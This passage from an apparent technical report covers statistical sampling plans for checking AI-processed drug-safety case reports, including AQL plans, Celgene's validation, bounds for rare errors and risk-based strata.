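| 7% | 57.0% | 5.6% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A plan that fails a batch for any error in the sample is nearly useless for ordinary errors. With a sample of 200 cases a month, software that gets 99% of cases right would fail in almost seven months out of eight, and staff would soon stop taking failures seriously. Allowing no errors is easier to defend for critical errors, such as a missed death, since few companies would want to write down an acceptable number of missed deaths. But if ten of the month's 10,000 cases contain a critical error, a sample of 200 will include none of them about 82% of the time, and the batch will pass.

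ISO has a separate standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), or ISO 2859-2, for plans that start from the limiting quality. It covers single lots and short series, where there is no run of earlier results to trigger stricter inspection. The 1985 edition, which it replaced, kept the consumer's risk usually below 10% and always below 13%. Under the 13% limit, the plan in the third column could have an acceptance number of nine, because a lot with 7% errors would then pass 10.1% of the time.

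ISO 2859-2 suits a one-off decision, such as whether to let new software go live, because next month's result can't correct a wrong one. The choice is less clear for monthly checks. An AQL plan is less likely to fail good software, but it relies on later months' checks to catch bad software. Successive months of AI output may not be similar enough for that, particularly when the vendor changes the model.

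The company can also use different plans for different kinds of error. ISO expects this in its 1999 edition, where the plans share one sample but have a separate acceptance number for each class. On the same 200 cases, an AQL of 2.5% gives an acceptance number of ten, which might suit major errors, while minor errors keep the limit of 14. For critical classes, the standard allows the responsible authority, here the company's quality department, to require a check of every item in the lot. A weaker option is for the department to fail any lot whose sample contains a single critical error. Each extra class gives a lot another way to fail, so the producer's overall risk is higher than for any one class.

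### What to do with a lot that fails

A factory can scrap a failed lot, rework it or return it to the supplier, but the usual remedy is to sort the whole lot. Under the ISO rules, a supplier may resubmit a lot only after someone has re-examined every item and the supplier is satisfied that all the faulty ones have been corrected or replaced.

If staff correct every error in failed lots and in the samples, the average error rate after checking is p × P(pass) × (N − n)/N. Under the invented plan, a 4% error rate falls only to 3.9%, because nearly every lot passes. A 7% rate also falls to 3.9%, because 43% of the lots fail and have all their errors corrected. A 10% rate falls to 0.9%. The highest average rate after checking is about 4.6%, which occurs when the software gets between 5% and 6% of cases wrong. The Department of Defense called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

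That is the closest the plan comes to a guarantee of about 4%, and it holds only if the reviewers find every error and actually carry out the full reviews. A failed month would leave the invented company with 9,800 more cases to check, which would take almost three years at 300 a month.

Full reviews add to the workload even when the software is good. At a true error rate of 4%, a month's lot fails only 1.5% of the time, but the occasional full review raises the average from 200 checks a month to about 350. At 7%, the average is about 4,400. A company that can't pay for a full review needs another response to a failure, such as searching the lot for the kind of error that caused it. In that case, neither the formula for the average error rate nor the 4.6% limit applies.

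Reporting deadlines cause a further problem. A buyer can hold a failed delivery of goods in a warehouse, but by the time a monthly lot of reports fails, many of its serious cases have already gone to the regulator.

Weekly lots would let the company decide sooner, but would require either many more checks or much less reliable decisions. About 2,300 reports arrive each week. At level II, each weekly lot needs a sample of 125, or roughly 540 checks a month, which is more than the budget allows. Level I fits the budget because it needs only 50 checks a week, with an acceptance number of five at an AQL of 4%. However, a weekly lot with 7% errors would then pass about 86% of the time, and one with 10% errors would pass 62% of the time.

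A better compromise is to keep the monthly lot and draw the 200 cases as they arrive, about seven a day. The Department of Defense allowed this as long as the inspector fixed the lot size in advance. If the sample reached the failing number early, the finished part of the lot failed at once, and a new lot began only after someone had found and corrected the cause. Suppose an update to the invented company's software caused errors in 20% of cases. The fifteenth error would appear after about 75 checks, on the eleventh or twelfth day of the month. The company could then still correct cases from the first days before their deadline.

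Double sampling also needs fewer checks on average than one large sample. Staff take a smaller first sample, pass or fail the batch at once if the result is clearly good or clearly bad, and take a second sample only if it falls in between. However, a team can't know in advance how many checkers it will need in a given month, which may be awkward if its staff is fixed.

### Tightened and reduced inspection

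Switching rules, which make inspection stricter or lighter according to recent results, provide the protection that a single AQL plan lacks. The Department of Defense set out the rules below, which apply to each class of error separately.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots fail out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row pass |
| Tightened to discontinued | Five lots in total fail during tightened inspection |
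| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row pass with few enough errors overall, production is steady and the company wants to reduce inspection |
| Reduced to normal | A lot fails, the result is borderline or production becomes irregular |

For the invented company, tightened inspection keeps the sample at 200 but lowers the acceptance number to 12. A lot with 7% errors then passes 35% of the time instead of 57%. After the fifth failed lot under tightened inspection, lots cannot be accepted by sample again until the supplier has corrected the process. For case reports, the equivalent would be returning to human review of every case.

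The rules were designed for factories, which may finish several lots a day, and they work slowly when lots are monthly. Suppose the software's true error rate is a constant 7%. The chance that at least two of the first five months fail is about 71%, which leaves about a 29% chance that tightened inspection has not begun by then. Once it begins, five failures take almost eight months on average. More than a year could pass, with 700 cases a month going out with errors, before sampling stopped under the rules. Reduced inspection requires at least ten months of good results, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

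Reduced inspection cuts the invented company's sample from 200 to 80, so the company is also less likely to notice a decline. Brown and Rutemiller calculated the long-run results of such schemes, including the share of lots that fail, the average sample size and the number of lots before inspection stops. A company could do the same calculation for its own error rates before adopting the rules, and the answers would be more useful to an inspector than the AQL alone.

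ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds skip-lot inspection as a further step for suppliers with consistently good results. Staff leave some randomly chosen lots unchecked. In the invented example, skipping a lot would leave 10,000 reports with no sample, which seems hard to justify for records that change with each new model. The edition also replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for calculating them, so a company that uses it can no longer just look up what its plan would let through.

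### An early application at Celgene

In 2019 the drug company Celgene and IBM Watson Health published what Celgene believed to be the first validation process for AI in pharmacovigilance. The process relied on an AQL plan, which Celgene used to approve software before routine use rather than to judge a month's output. The two companies paid for the work and employed everyone who carried it out.

Celgene took 20,000 case reports for 2015 and 2016 from its safety database, with about 50,000 source documents. Half of the cases were serious, and 63% were spontaneous reports, which came from outside any trial or study. Staff converted the documents to machine-readable text and marked the relevant facts by hand, using a dictionary of 122 concepts. Developers trained the software on 80% of the material, adjusted it on 10% and tested it on the last 10%. They built "cognitive services", each for one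 task, such as finding the suspected medicine, coding the reaction or classifying seriousness.

A service first had to reach an F1 score of at least 75%. Pharmacovigilance experts then checked a sample of its true positives, the outputs that matched the human annotations. Celgene classed any faults as minor, with an AQL of 4%, and chose general inspection level II. If a service had fewer than 150 true positives, the experts checked them all against the same 4% limit. A service that failed went back to its developer for retuning and was then checked again. Eventually 126 services passed: 43 for spontaneous reports, 45 for clinical trial cases and 38 for medical literature.

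Celgene chose this design partly because regulators had not specified how to validate AI for pharmacovigilance, while the FDA recognised the Z1.4 standard. The experts had begun by checking every true positive, which took too long. An AQL plan was also easy to repeat across many services and needed no complicated statistics. Level II seemed right because the services had no track record.

The decision to sample only true positives is harder to defend, because the sample can never include an omission. Suppose a set of test documents contains 1,000 mentions of suspected medicines. A service finds 750, misses 250 and adds 250 false ones. Its precision, recall and F1 score are all 75%, so it qualifies for the final check. The lot consists of the 750 outputs that match the annotations, and level II requires a sample of 80. If all 80 are right, the service passes with a perfect score, even though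 it missed a quarter of the mentions.

Celgene had looked at omissions earlier, during training, when its experts reviewed every false positive and false negative in the test data. For yes-or-no services, such as those that decide whether a document contains a case, they also reviewed the true negatives. They compared each result with the annotations, the database or the source documents and told the developers whether it was really wrong. They often traced a group of errors to a company rule that the software could then learn. The F1 score also reflected omissions, though the 75% threshold was loose.

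This earlier review partly answers the objection because it covered facts that a human annotator had marked and the software had missed. It would have caught a fact that both had missed only if an expert happened to notice it in the source.

Every output in the sampled check already agreed with the annotation, so an expert could mark one wrong only if the software and the annotator had made the same mistake. The 4% limit therefore applied only to these shared mistakes, and a service's overall error rate could be higher. Shared mistakes were still worth checking for, because Celgene had found misspellings, inconsistent labels and annotator bias in its material.

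One of Celgene's examples shows how such a sample can mislead. Most of the training cases for the service that identified the reporter's country came from the United States, and the service couldn't recognise other countries. A sample of its true positives would have consisted almost entirely of American reporters with the correct country, so it would probably have passed. The team noticed the problem and retrained the service before approval.

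The single tolerance of 4% also doesn't reflect how harmful different errors can be. The scheme Celgene followed classed defects by the harm they could do, and allowed 0% for critical defects, 2.5% for major ones and 4% for minor ones. Celgene put all its services in the minor class because experts had taken part throughout and each service had already reached the F1 threshold. These are reasons to expect fewer errors, but they don't make any single error less harmful. A wrong seriousness category can delay a report by weeks, yet it had the same tolerance as a wrong country. If Celgene had classed seriousness errors as major, the acceptance number for a sample of 200 would have been 10 instead of 14. A service with 7% errors would then have passed about 17% of the time instead of 57%.

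Allowing retests also weakened the check. A service with a 7% error rate that retuning did not improve would have a 57% chance of passing the first check of 200 outputs, an 82% chance of passing by the second and a 92% chance by the third. Celgene recognised this danger and recommended limiting the number of retests. A plan based on limiting quality would have suited these one-off approvals better, because a poor service would have had a much smaller chance of passing on each attempt.

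The published process is best regarded as an initial check, because Celgene intended the experts to keep reviewing the services' outputs in routine use. Celgene also suggested lighter inspection for services with a good record and stricter inspection after repeated failures, much as the switching rules do.

Later American guidance supports a separate tolerance for each kind of error. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, the FDA's January 2025 draft on AI in regulatory decisions proposes that the evidence a model needs should depend on how people will use it and what an error could cause. The draft also covers uses after a medicine goes on sale. By that principle, a service that classifies seriousness would need stronger evidence than one that records the reporter's country, even if both had the same F1 score.

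## What a sample can show about rare errors

An acceptance plan with 200 checks can usually distinguish a 4% error rate from a 10% one, but the most harmful errors are much rarer. A missed death might occur in one report in 1,000, so most samples of a few hundred reports will not contain one. The company then has to decide how much to rely on a clean result.

The calculations below again treat each report as either right or wrong, here based on whether it contains one particular error. They assume that staff choose reports at random and recognise every error they see. Real reviewers miss some errors, so the samples need to be larger than calculated.

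### The chance of seeing at least one error

If a share p of reports contains the error, the chance that n sampled reports are all free of it is (1 − p)^n, as in the plan with ten records. The chance of seeing the error at least once is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 checks and an error rate of 1%, (1 − p)^n is 0.99^300, or 0.049, so staff have a 95.1% chance of seeing the error. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance at any other rate, which is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies both formulas to the invented company.

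| Share of reports with the error | Faulty reports per 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks for a 95% chance | Time at 300 checks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95.1% | 299 | 1 month |
| 0.5% | 50 | 77.8% | 598 | 2 months |
| 0.1% | 10 | 25.9% | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.0% | 29,956 | 100 months |

An error that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many checks to find. The company's 300 monthly checks match the 1% row almost exactly, but at an error rate of 0.1% the staff would find no errors in about three months out of four. At 0.01%, they would need more than eight years for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The 95% is a convention, so other levels can be used. For an error rate of 0.1%, an 80% chance takes 1,609 checks and a 99% chance takes 4,603.

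These figures hold whether the faulty reports arrive evenly through the month or all in one week, as long as every report has the same chance of selection. They don't hold if staff simply check 300 reports that arrived on the same day. If the software misreads one hospital's form and that hospital sends its forms on Mondays, a sample of Tuesday's reports will include none of those errors.

### What zero errors in 300 supports

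Suppose the staff check 300 reports and find no missed deaths. The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time. Finding it means solving the same equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, this time for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 checks the rule gives 1%, and the exact value is 0.99%.

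In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) advised surgeons to use the rule for samples of more than 30. Some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the month's reports, or 100 in 10,000, contain a missed death. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, at least 95% of such samples would have revealed an error. It doesn't mean that 100 deaths were missed, or that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. The company also can't tell from this sample whether there were no missed deaths or ten, since a month with ten would produce the same clean sample about 74% of the time.

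*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical case from an earlier paper that shows how weak the evidence from a sample with no events can be. An established contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues visible on X-rays, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. The old agent would also produce no reactions in about 78% of groups that size, so the result gives little reason to switch.

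Statistical software may give a higher limit for the same data. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. When the sample contains no errors, the lower end is already at zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. For 300 clean reports, that limit is 1.22%. A company should choose one convention before it sees the results and name it in its records.

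The rule also stops working as soon as staff find an error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* names this as a main shortcoming, because people who compare an error-free sample with one that contains errors may end up mixing methods. The binomial distribution works for both. One error in 300 gives an upper 95% bound of 1.57%, and two errors give 2.08%. A single missed death in the sample raises the bound from about 100 reports in the month to about 157.

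The paper also notes that the more bounds someone combines, the more pessimistic the result becomes. Suppose staff check 300 reports for 20 kinds of error and find none. Each kind has an upper bound of 1%, and adding these bounds suggests that as many as 20% of reports could be faulty. But all 300 reports were free of all 20 kinds, so the upper bound for reports with any of these errors is also 1%.

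### When the batch is finite

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n ignores the size of the batch, which is harmless for small samples but not once staff check a large share of the reports. If K of the N reports are faulty, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is

P(none) = (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors in all

With a single faulty report, the product reduces to 1 − n/N. To have a 95% chance of finding one faulty report among 10,000, staff must check 9,500. The company's 300 checks give it a 3% chance of finding that report. With ten faulty reports, about 2,590 checks are enough, compared with 2,995 under the simpler formula. With 100 faulty reports, the correction only reduces the necessary sample from 299 to 294.

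The correction applies only to conclusions about that batch. Suppose staff check all 10,000 reports and find no missed deaths. They then know that the month's records contain none, apart from any they overlooked. But the month's reports are only a sample of everything the software might process, so it could still miss deaths in later months. By the rule of three, its underlying error rate could be as high as 0.03%, or about three reports in each later month.

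A company may want to simplify sampling by always checking the same percentage of each batch. The next table shows how well a 3% sample works when 1% of the reports in a batch are faulty.

| Reports in the batch | Faulty reports | Size of a 3% sample | Chance that the sample includes a faulty report | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 3% | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 26% | 258 |
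| 10,000 | 100 | 300 | 95% | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 298 |

The protection depends mainly on the number of checks, so a fixed percentage leaves small batches almost unprotected and requires far more checks than necessary on large ones. The invented company's monthly total stays at 10,000, but it has the same problem with small groups of reports within that total. If only 100 of the reports are in Hungarian, a 3% sample includes about three of them, and the company can learn almost nothing from them about how well the software handles Hungarian. It can learn more about such a group only by checking more of it, which means sampling some groups at higher rates than others.

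### Many kinds of rare error

Software can produce many kinds of error, each of which may be rare. Suppose 20 kinds each occur independently in 0.1% of reports. A monthly sample of 300 reports has a 26% chance of including any given kind, so staff would miss about 15 of the 20 each month.

The sample would contain six errors on average, with only about a 0.25% chance of containing none. Staff would find and fix rare errors almost every month, which could easily look reassuring even though most kinds went unseen. The company would need about 5,965 checks, or 20 months of work, to have a 95% chance of seeing all 20 kinds at least once.

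In a typical month's sample, four or more of the roughly five kinds of error would appear only once. When most kinds appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. If staff instead keep seeing the same two kinds, they have better grounds for thinking they know the main weaknesses.

With so few examples, staff learn more from reading the errors than from counting them. CIOMS gives the example of software that removes patients' names from text. Leaving in a full name after "Mr" and leaving in the initials "AF" each count as one miss, but only the first points to an obvious weakness. Users who see the full name may lose trust in the software even if it removes nearly every other name. With "AF", an expert might not be able to tell whether the letters are someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation.

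A single error found in a sample can also help staff find others like it. If a checker finds that the software has read a British date in the American order, staff can search the month's 10,000 records for other ambiguous dates from British sources. That takes much less work than finding more cases by sampling.

### Pooling a year of samples

Over twelve months, the invented company checks 3,600 of its 120,000 reports. If none of them contains a missed death, the upper bound falls to 3/3,600, or about 0.083%. The chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in 0.1% of reports rises from 26% to 97%. For an error that occurs in 0.01% of reports, it rises from 3% to 30%.

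Pooling lowers the upper bound on the error rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of faulty reports that might have gone out unnoticed. A rate of 0.083% in 120,000 reports is about 100 reports, the same number as for one clean month. The annual result also arrives after nearly all the reporting deadlines have passed.

The pooled figure is a bound on the average rate over the year, even if the rate changed from month to month, because the company took equal samples from equal batches. It applies to any single month, or to the next one, only if the rate stayed the same. Suppose the software missed no deaths from January to November, and a December update caused it to miss deaths in 1% of reports. The December sample would still have about a 5% chance of containing no missed deaths. Twelve months of samples without a missed death are therefore compatible with a December rate of 1%, twelve times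 the pooled bound.

The company can partly check whether the rate stayed the same. A new model version, product or source of reports is a reason to stop pooling and start again. CIOMS notes that reporting practices vary over time and between types of reporter, so the rate can drift even if the software doesn't change.

### What it costs to compare two error rates

A company often wants to know whether one version of its software makes fewer errors than another, or whether this month was worse than last month. Such comparisons need much larger samples than finding a single error. Suppose staff find three errors in 300 reports one month and six in 300 the next. The observed rate doubled from 1% to 2%, but even if the true rate had stayed the same, nine errors would split at least this unevenly between the two months about half the time.

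The usual way to plan a comparison is to fix two risks. The significance level, normally 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. An approximate formula for the number of reports in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For error rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 reports in each group. The invented company would need almost eight months of checks for each version. With only 300 in each group, the power is about 17%, so the company would miss a genuine doubling of its error rate about five times out of six.

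Differences in the rates of rarer errors are practically impossible to detect. Staff would need about 23,500 reports in each group to distinguish an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, which means six and a half years of checks for each group. Large changes are much easier to detect. A rise from 1% to 5% requires only about 280 reports per group, so staff could find it by comparing two monthly samples.

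For a field with only two possible values, such as serious or non-serious, the company can save most of this work by running both versions on the same reports and having staff check only those where the versions disagree. Exactly one version is wrong on each of those reports. When the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the report doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If the versions have error rates of 1% and 2% and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 70 of 2,300 reports. CIOMS recommends examining such disagreements for a different reason, to understand what kind of improvement a new system brings.

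Checking only the reports on which the two versions differ saves work, but staff never see the reports on which both made the same mistake. Two versions from the same vendor may share many mistakes. The comparison can therefore show which version is better, but not whether either is good enough.

### Using what validation has already shown

The rule of three uses only the month's sample. A Bayesian estimate can also include earlier evidence, such as the results of testing the software on 1,000 reports before it went live. The analyst first states a prior, a distribution that shows how plausible each error rate seemed before the sample, and then updates it with the new results.

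The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior for error rates. Its average is a/(a + b), and using it is like having already seen a errors in a + b reports. After r errors in n new reports, the updated distribution is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The table shows how the choice of prior changes the conclusion from 300 error-free reports. The last two priors are invented for the example.

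| Prior | What it represents | Average rate after 300 clean reports | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate from 0% to 100% equally plausible | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Another common "neutral" choice, the Jeffreys prior | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Beta(1, 99) | A cautious guess of 1%, held loosely | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| Beta(1, 999) | One error in 1,000 validation reports | 0.08% | 0.23% |

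The bounds also have a more natural meaning than confidence limits, because the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, given the prior. But the choice of prior matters, and the two that analysts usually call neutral give quite different bounds. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the contrast-agent example and concluded that such priors aren't neutral when a sample contains no events. They also pointed out that both priors put half of their probability on rates above 50%. No one who had tested the software would believe that it misses deaths in most reports.

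They therefore favour a prior that reflects what people know. For the new contrast agent, they assume an expected risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their upper bound is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

Validation data are real evidence about the same software, but the validation reports may have been easier than those it handles in use, or simply different. CIOMS warns that performance estimates can be too optimistic when the test data cover the same medicines and reactions as the training data but the software has to handle a broader range in use. Developers may also have added examples of a rare event to the test set because a random set would contain too few, and this can distort the results. Later changes in the software or the incoming reports make the evidence even less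 relevant.

A strong prior can then make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose the true error rate in routine use is 1% and the month's sample contains three errors. With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the updated average is 4/1,300, or 0.31%, less than a third of the rate in the sample, because the 1,000 validation reports outweigh the 300 new ones. A month with no errors in the sample lowers the upper bound only from 0.30% to 0.23%, so most of the apparent assurance comes from the validation.

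The company could reasonably use the validation prior to plan its checks if the software version and the mix of reports have stayed the same. In a quality record for an inspector, it should show the bound from the month's sample alone beside the Bayesian bound, so that the inspector can see how much of the claim depends on the older data. If the month's sample and the validation data clearly disagree, the company should investigate why before combining them.

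Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious estimate of an error rate can make a later calculation less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. When the false-positive rate was taken from the rule of three, the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. An estimate based on all the available information gave 5.3%, so the "conservative" rate had understated the probability of disease.

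Something similar could happen with an unusual case report. Suppose the software records a reaction nobody has linked to the medicine before, and one report in 10,000 actually describes it. If an assessor assumes that the software invents this entry in 1% of reports, the upper bound from a clean sample, only about 1% of these entries would be genuine. With the 0.08% average from the table, about 12% would be. An assessor who used the upper bound could dismiss an early sign of harm as a software error, although opening the source document would show whether the entry was genuine.

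### Very rare failures that do great harm

*Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance* (Kjoersvik and Bate, 2022) examines how automated processing might affect the discovery of such harms. It defines a black swan as an unexpected link between a medicine and a reaction that greatly changes the medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and that some people later feel they could have spotted earlier. A software error could delay the discovery of a black swan but is not one itself. Machine learning is a particular concern because it learns from past reports and might treat the first signs of something new as noise.

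They argue that many black swans would not be especially difficult for the software, because only the medical link is surprising. For example, cisapride, a stomach medicine, was found to cause QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical cycle. The link seemed implausible at the time, but QT prolongation was already a familiar reaction to other drugs. Software could have recorded each report in the usual way, and analysts could then have noticed the reports accumulating.

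Practolol, a heart drug, is a harder case, in which both the drug's effect and the reports were unusual. It caused a previously unknown syndrome that included scarring of the abdominal lining, and reporters described it in nonspecific terms. With silicone breast implants, reports of suspected autoimmune-like disorders came late or not at all, and intake software cannot make up for missing reports.

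For cases like practolol, Kjoersvik and Bate suggest safeguards. The software should show a confidence level for its predictions and pass a report to a person when it can't make a sound prediction. Staff should watch for changes in the incoming data, with preset thresholds that trigger human review. Kjoersvik and Bate also suggest running two very different methods side by side and regularly testing the software with inputs designed to make it fail.

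In their examples of poor design, a duplicate detector could wrongly treat a sudden cluster of similar reports as copies of one report. A tool that corrects unlikely values could change an extreme dose that was real, and one that removes personal details could also delete a clinically useful fact. Software that summarises a long call could leave out the one important sentence.

The article is an opinion piece by employees of two drug companies, MSD and GSK, and it doesn't test whether the safeguards work. Its claim that ordinary-looking reports should cause no trouble seems reasonable, but depends on the software handling ordinary reports well. Kjoersvik and Bate also acknowledge that manual processing has not necessarily been good at revealing black swans, so full human review could also miss them.

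An average error rate can't answer the question because it gives every report the same weight. Suppose eight of the invented company's 120,000 reports in a year describe a new and dangerous skin reaction, and the software codes all eight as an ordinary rash. The error rate is 100% for the reports that matter most, but these errors affect fewer than 0.01% of the year's reports. The company's 3,600 checks have only a 22% chance of including any of the eight. If they do include one, the annual summary will probably show a single coding error in 3,600 records.

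*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes the same problem with laboratory mistakes such as putting one patient's blood in a tube labelled for another. Missing these mistakes can endanger patients while barely changing overall accuracy. CIOMS contrasts missed duplicates, which are common in a large database but do little harm, with late detection of a very serious reaction to a medicine that huge numbers of people are taking. Such late detection is very rare but could have dramatic consequences for public health.

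One response is to weight errors by how serious their consequences are. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, show how cost-sensitive targets can bring a model's measured performance closer to its practical value, and Kjoersvik and Bate recommend considering the consequences of missing a rare event when judging a model. This works for missed deaths, which staff can define, count and rank above misspelt addresses. It works less well for a reaction nobody has imagined, because there are no past examples to count and no sound basis for deciding how much weight a miss should carry.

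Deliberate tests offer more direct evidence. The company could write 300 realistic reports of reactions that don't appear in its past data, run them through the software and check whether the important facts are preserved. If they were preserved in all 300, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate for reports of that kind. An error-free random sample of 300 gives the same bound for all reports together, nearly all of them routine. But the test's bound would cover only the kinds of unexpected reaction that its writers had thought of, and practolol's syndrome would probably not have been among them.

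## Risk-based sampling: checking some reports more than others

A simple random sample gives every report the same chance of being checked, so a web form about a mild headache is as likely to be checked as a hospital letter about a death. Risk-based sampling gives some reports a higher chance than others. It usually finds more errors, or worse ones, with the same number of checks, but the results are harder to interpret because the sample no longer resembles the month's reports.

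### Likely errors and harmful errors

"Risk" can mean the chance that a report contains an error or the harm that the error would do, and a report that is high on one is often low on the other. A report in smudged handwriting is likely to contain an error, but it may describe a mild and well-known reaction. A typed letter about a death is easy for software to read, but a mistake in it could keep the death from appearing in a safety search.

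The next table shows four invented reports. An error in a report of a mild rash counts as one point of harm. Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm.

| Report | Chance of an error | Harm if wrong | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten form about a mild rash | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Handwritten letter about liver failure | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Typed hospital letter about a death | 1% | 100 | 1 |
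| Web form about a headache | 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |

If staff had time to check two of these reports, they would choose the two handwritten ones if they ranked reports by the chance of an error, or the liver failure and the death if they ranked them by harm. If they had time for only one, they would choose the death if they ranked by harm alone, or the liver failure if they ranked by expected harm.

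The points are a matter of judgement, and they can change the ranking. The letter about the death ranks above the handwritten form about the rash only if an error in the letter is more than ten times as harmful. Few people would dispute that it is, but it is much harder to say how many wrong start dates are as bad as one missing medicine. The company should agree on the points before it draws the sample, and test whether doubling or halving any of them would change which reports staff check.

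### Risk matrices from the FDA and CIOMS

American and international guidance both recommend more oversight where the risk is higher, but they define risk differently. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) combines two ratings into what it calls model risk, which rises with either one. Model influence is how much a decision depends on the model compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

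The FDA published the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finalized it. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026, and the US health department's guidance database also lists it as a draft.

In one of the draft's hypothetical examples, a drug manufacturer uses an AI system to check the volume in every vial from images, and staff separately measure a representative sample from each batch. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the release of a batch doesn't depend on the AI system alone, so model influence is low and the model risk is medium. In another example, a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Decision consequence and model influence are both high, so the model risk is high.

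For rare errors, the invented company has only a weak argument that its 300 monthly checks reduce the influence of its software in the same way. The manufacturer measures its sample before it releases the batch, and a badly set filling machine would probably affect many vials. The company may check its sample after many serious cases have gone to the regulator, and a rare reading error may affect only a few reports. The software alone still determines the seriousness category of the 9,700 reports that nobody checks.

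Model influence also differs from the chance of an error. Software that assigns the seriousness category without review has high influence even if it is almost always right. The FDA's matrix is therefore better for deciding which tasks need strict checks than for choosing which reports to check. For example, assigning a seriousness category without review would rank above drafting a narrative that an assessor rewrites.

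The draft lists processing adverse event information as an example of AI use and calls for confidence intervals with every performance estimate. For medicines already on sale, companies generally keep this kind of documentation themselves and show it to the FDA on request, for example during an inspection.

CIOMS characterises risk by the impact and likelihood of a negative outcome, which is closer to expected harm. It also considers how easily people could detect a problem. Its examples of high-risk contexts are public health emergencies, new substances and clinical trial cases. A company could give such reports extra checks. CIOMS also describes a Canadian government questionnaire that scores automated decision systems. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards, and the score places a system in one of four impact levels.

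Neither the FDA nor CIOMS gives a formula for using these ratings to decide how many checks each group of reports should get. The Canadian score can't be used for this either, because it applies to a whole system. Broad ratings also discard information that a sampling plan needs. A company might well rate both the liver failure and the death in the table as "high", although one has five times the expected harm of the other.

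### Strata and groups reviewed in full

To sample reports at different rates, the company divides them into strata, which are non-overlapping groups that together include every report. Staff then draw a separate random sample from each stratum. They must know which stratum a report belongs to before they check it, so the strata have to be based on features such as document type, language, product or reporter. A label the software assigned, such as "non-serious", is a less reliable basis because it may be wrong.

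Strata are most useful when error rates differ widely between them. CIOMS describes a trial in which an LLM extracted case data. Match scores for the extracted fields ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies and from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes, which help people who take a company's medicines. These scores suggest that source type would be a sensible basis for strata, although they aren't error rates for finished case reports.

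If a stratum is small and errors in it could do great harm, staff can check every report in it. Suppose 60 reporters in one month tick a box to say that the patient died. Checking all 60 reports leaves 240 checks for the other 9,940. The error rate for the 60 then has no sampling error, though reviewers can still overlook mistakes.

Clinical trial monitors, who visit hospitals to check trial records, work in a similar way. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, one monitor reports usually checking all the informed consent forms, unless a study has too many patients. Another says that after a critical finding, such as a serious adverse event that nobody documented, they tell the trial team to check the other patients' data for the same problem.

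CIOMS also suggests full review after a failure. If software misses signs of seriousness, staff could review every case it classified as non-serious until they understand and fix the problem. In the invented company, this could mean reviewing 6,000 reports a month, as many as it normally checks in 20 months. The company would need more staff or a way to narrow the search.

### Weighting the results

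Suppose the company uses three strata. In the invented figures below, an error means a major or critical one.

| Stratum | Reports | Error rate | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and handwritten forms | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| Emails and letters | 2,500 | 1.6% | 40 |
| Web forms | 7,000 | 0.5% | 35 |
| All reports | 10,000 | 0.95% | 95 |

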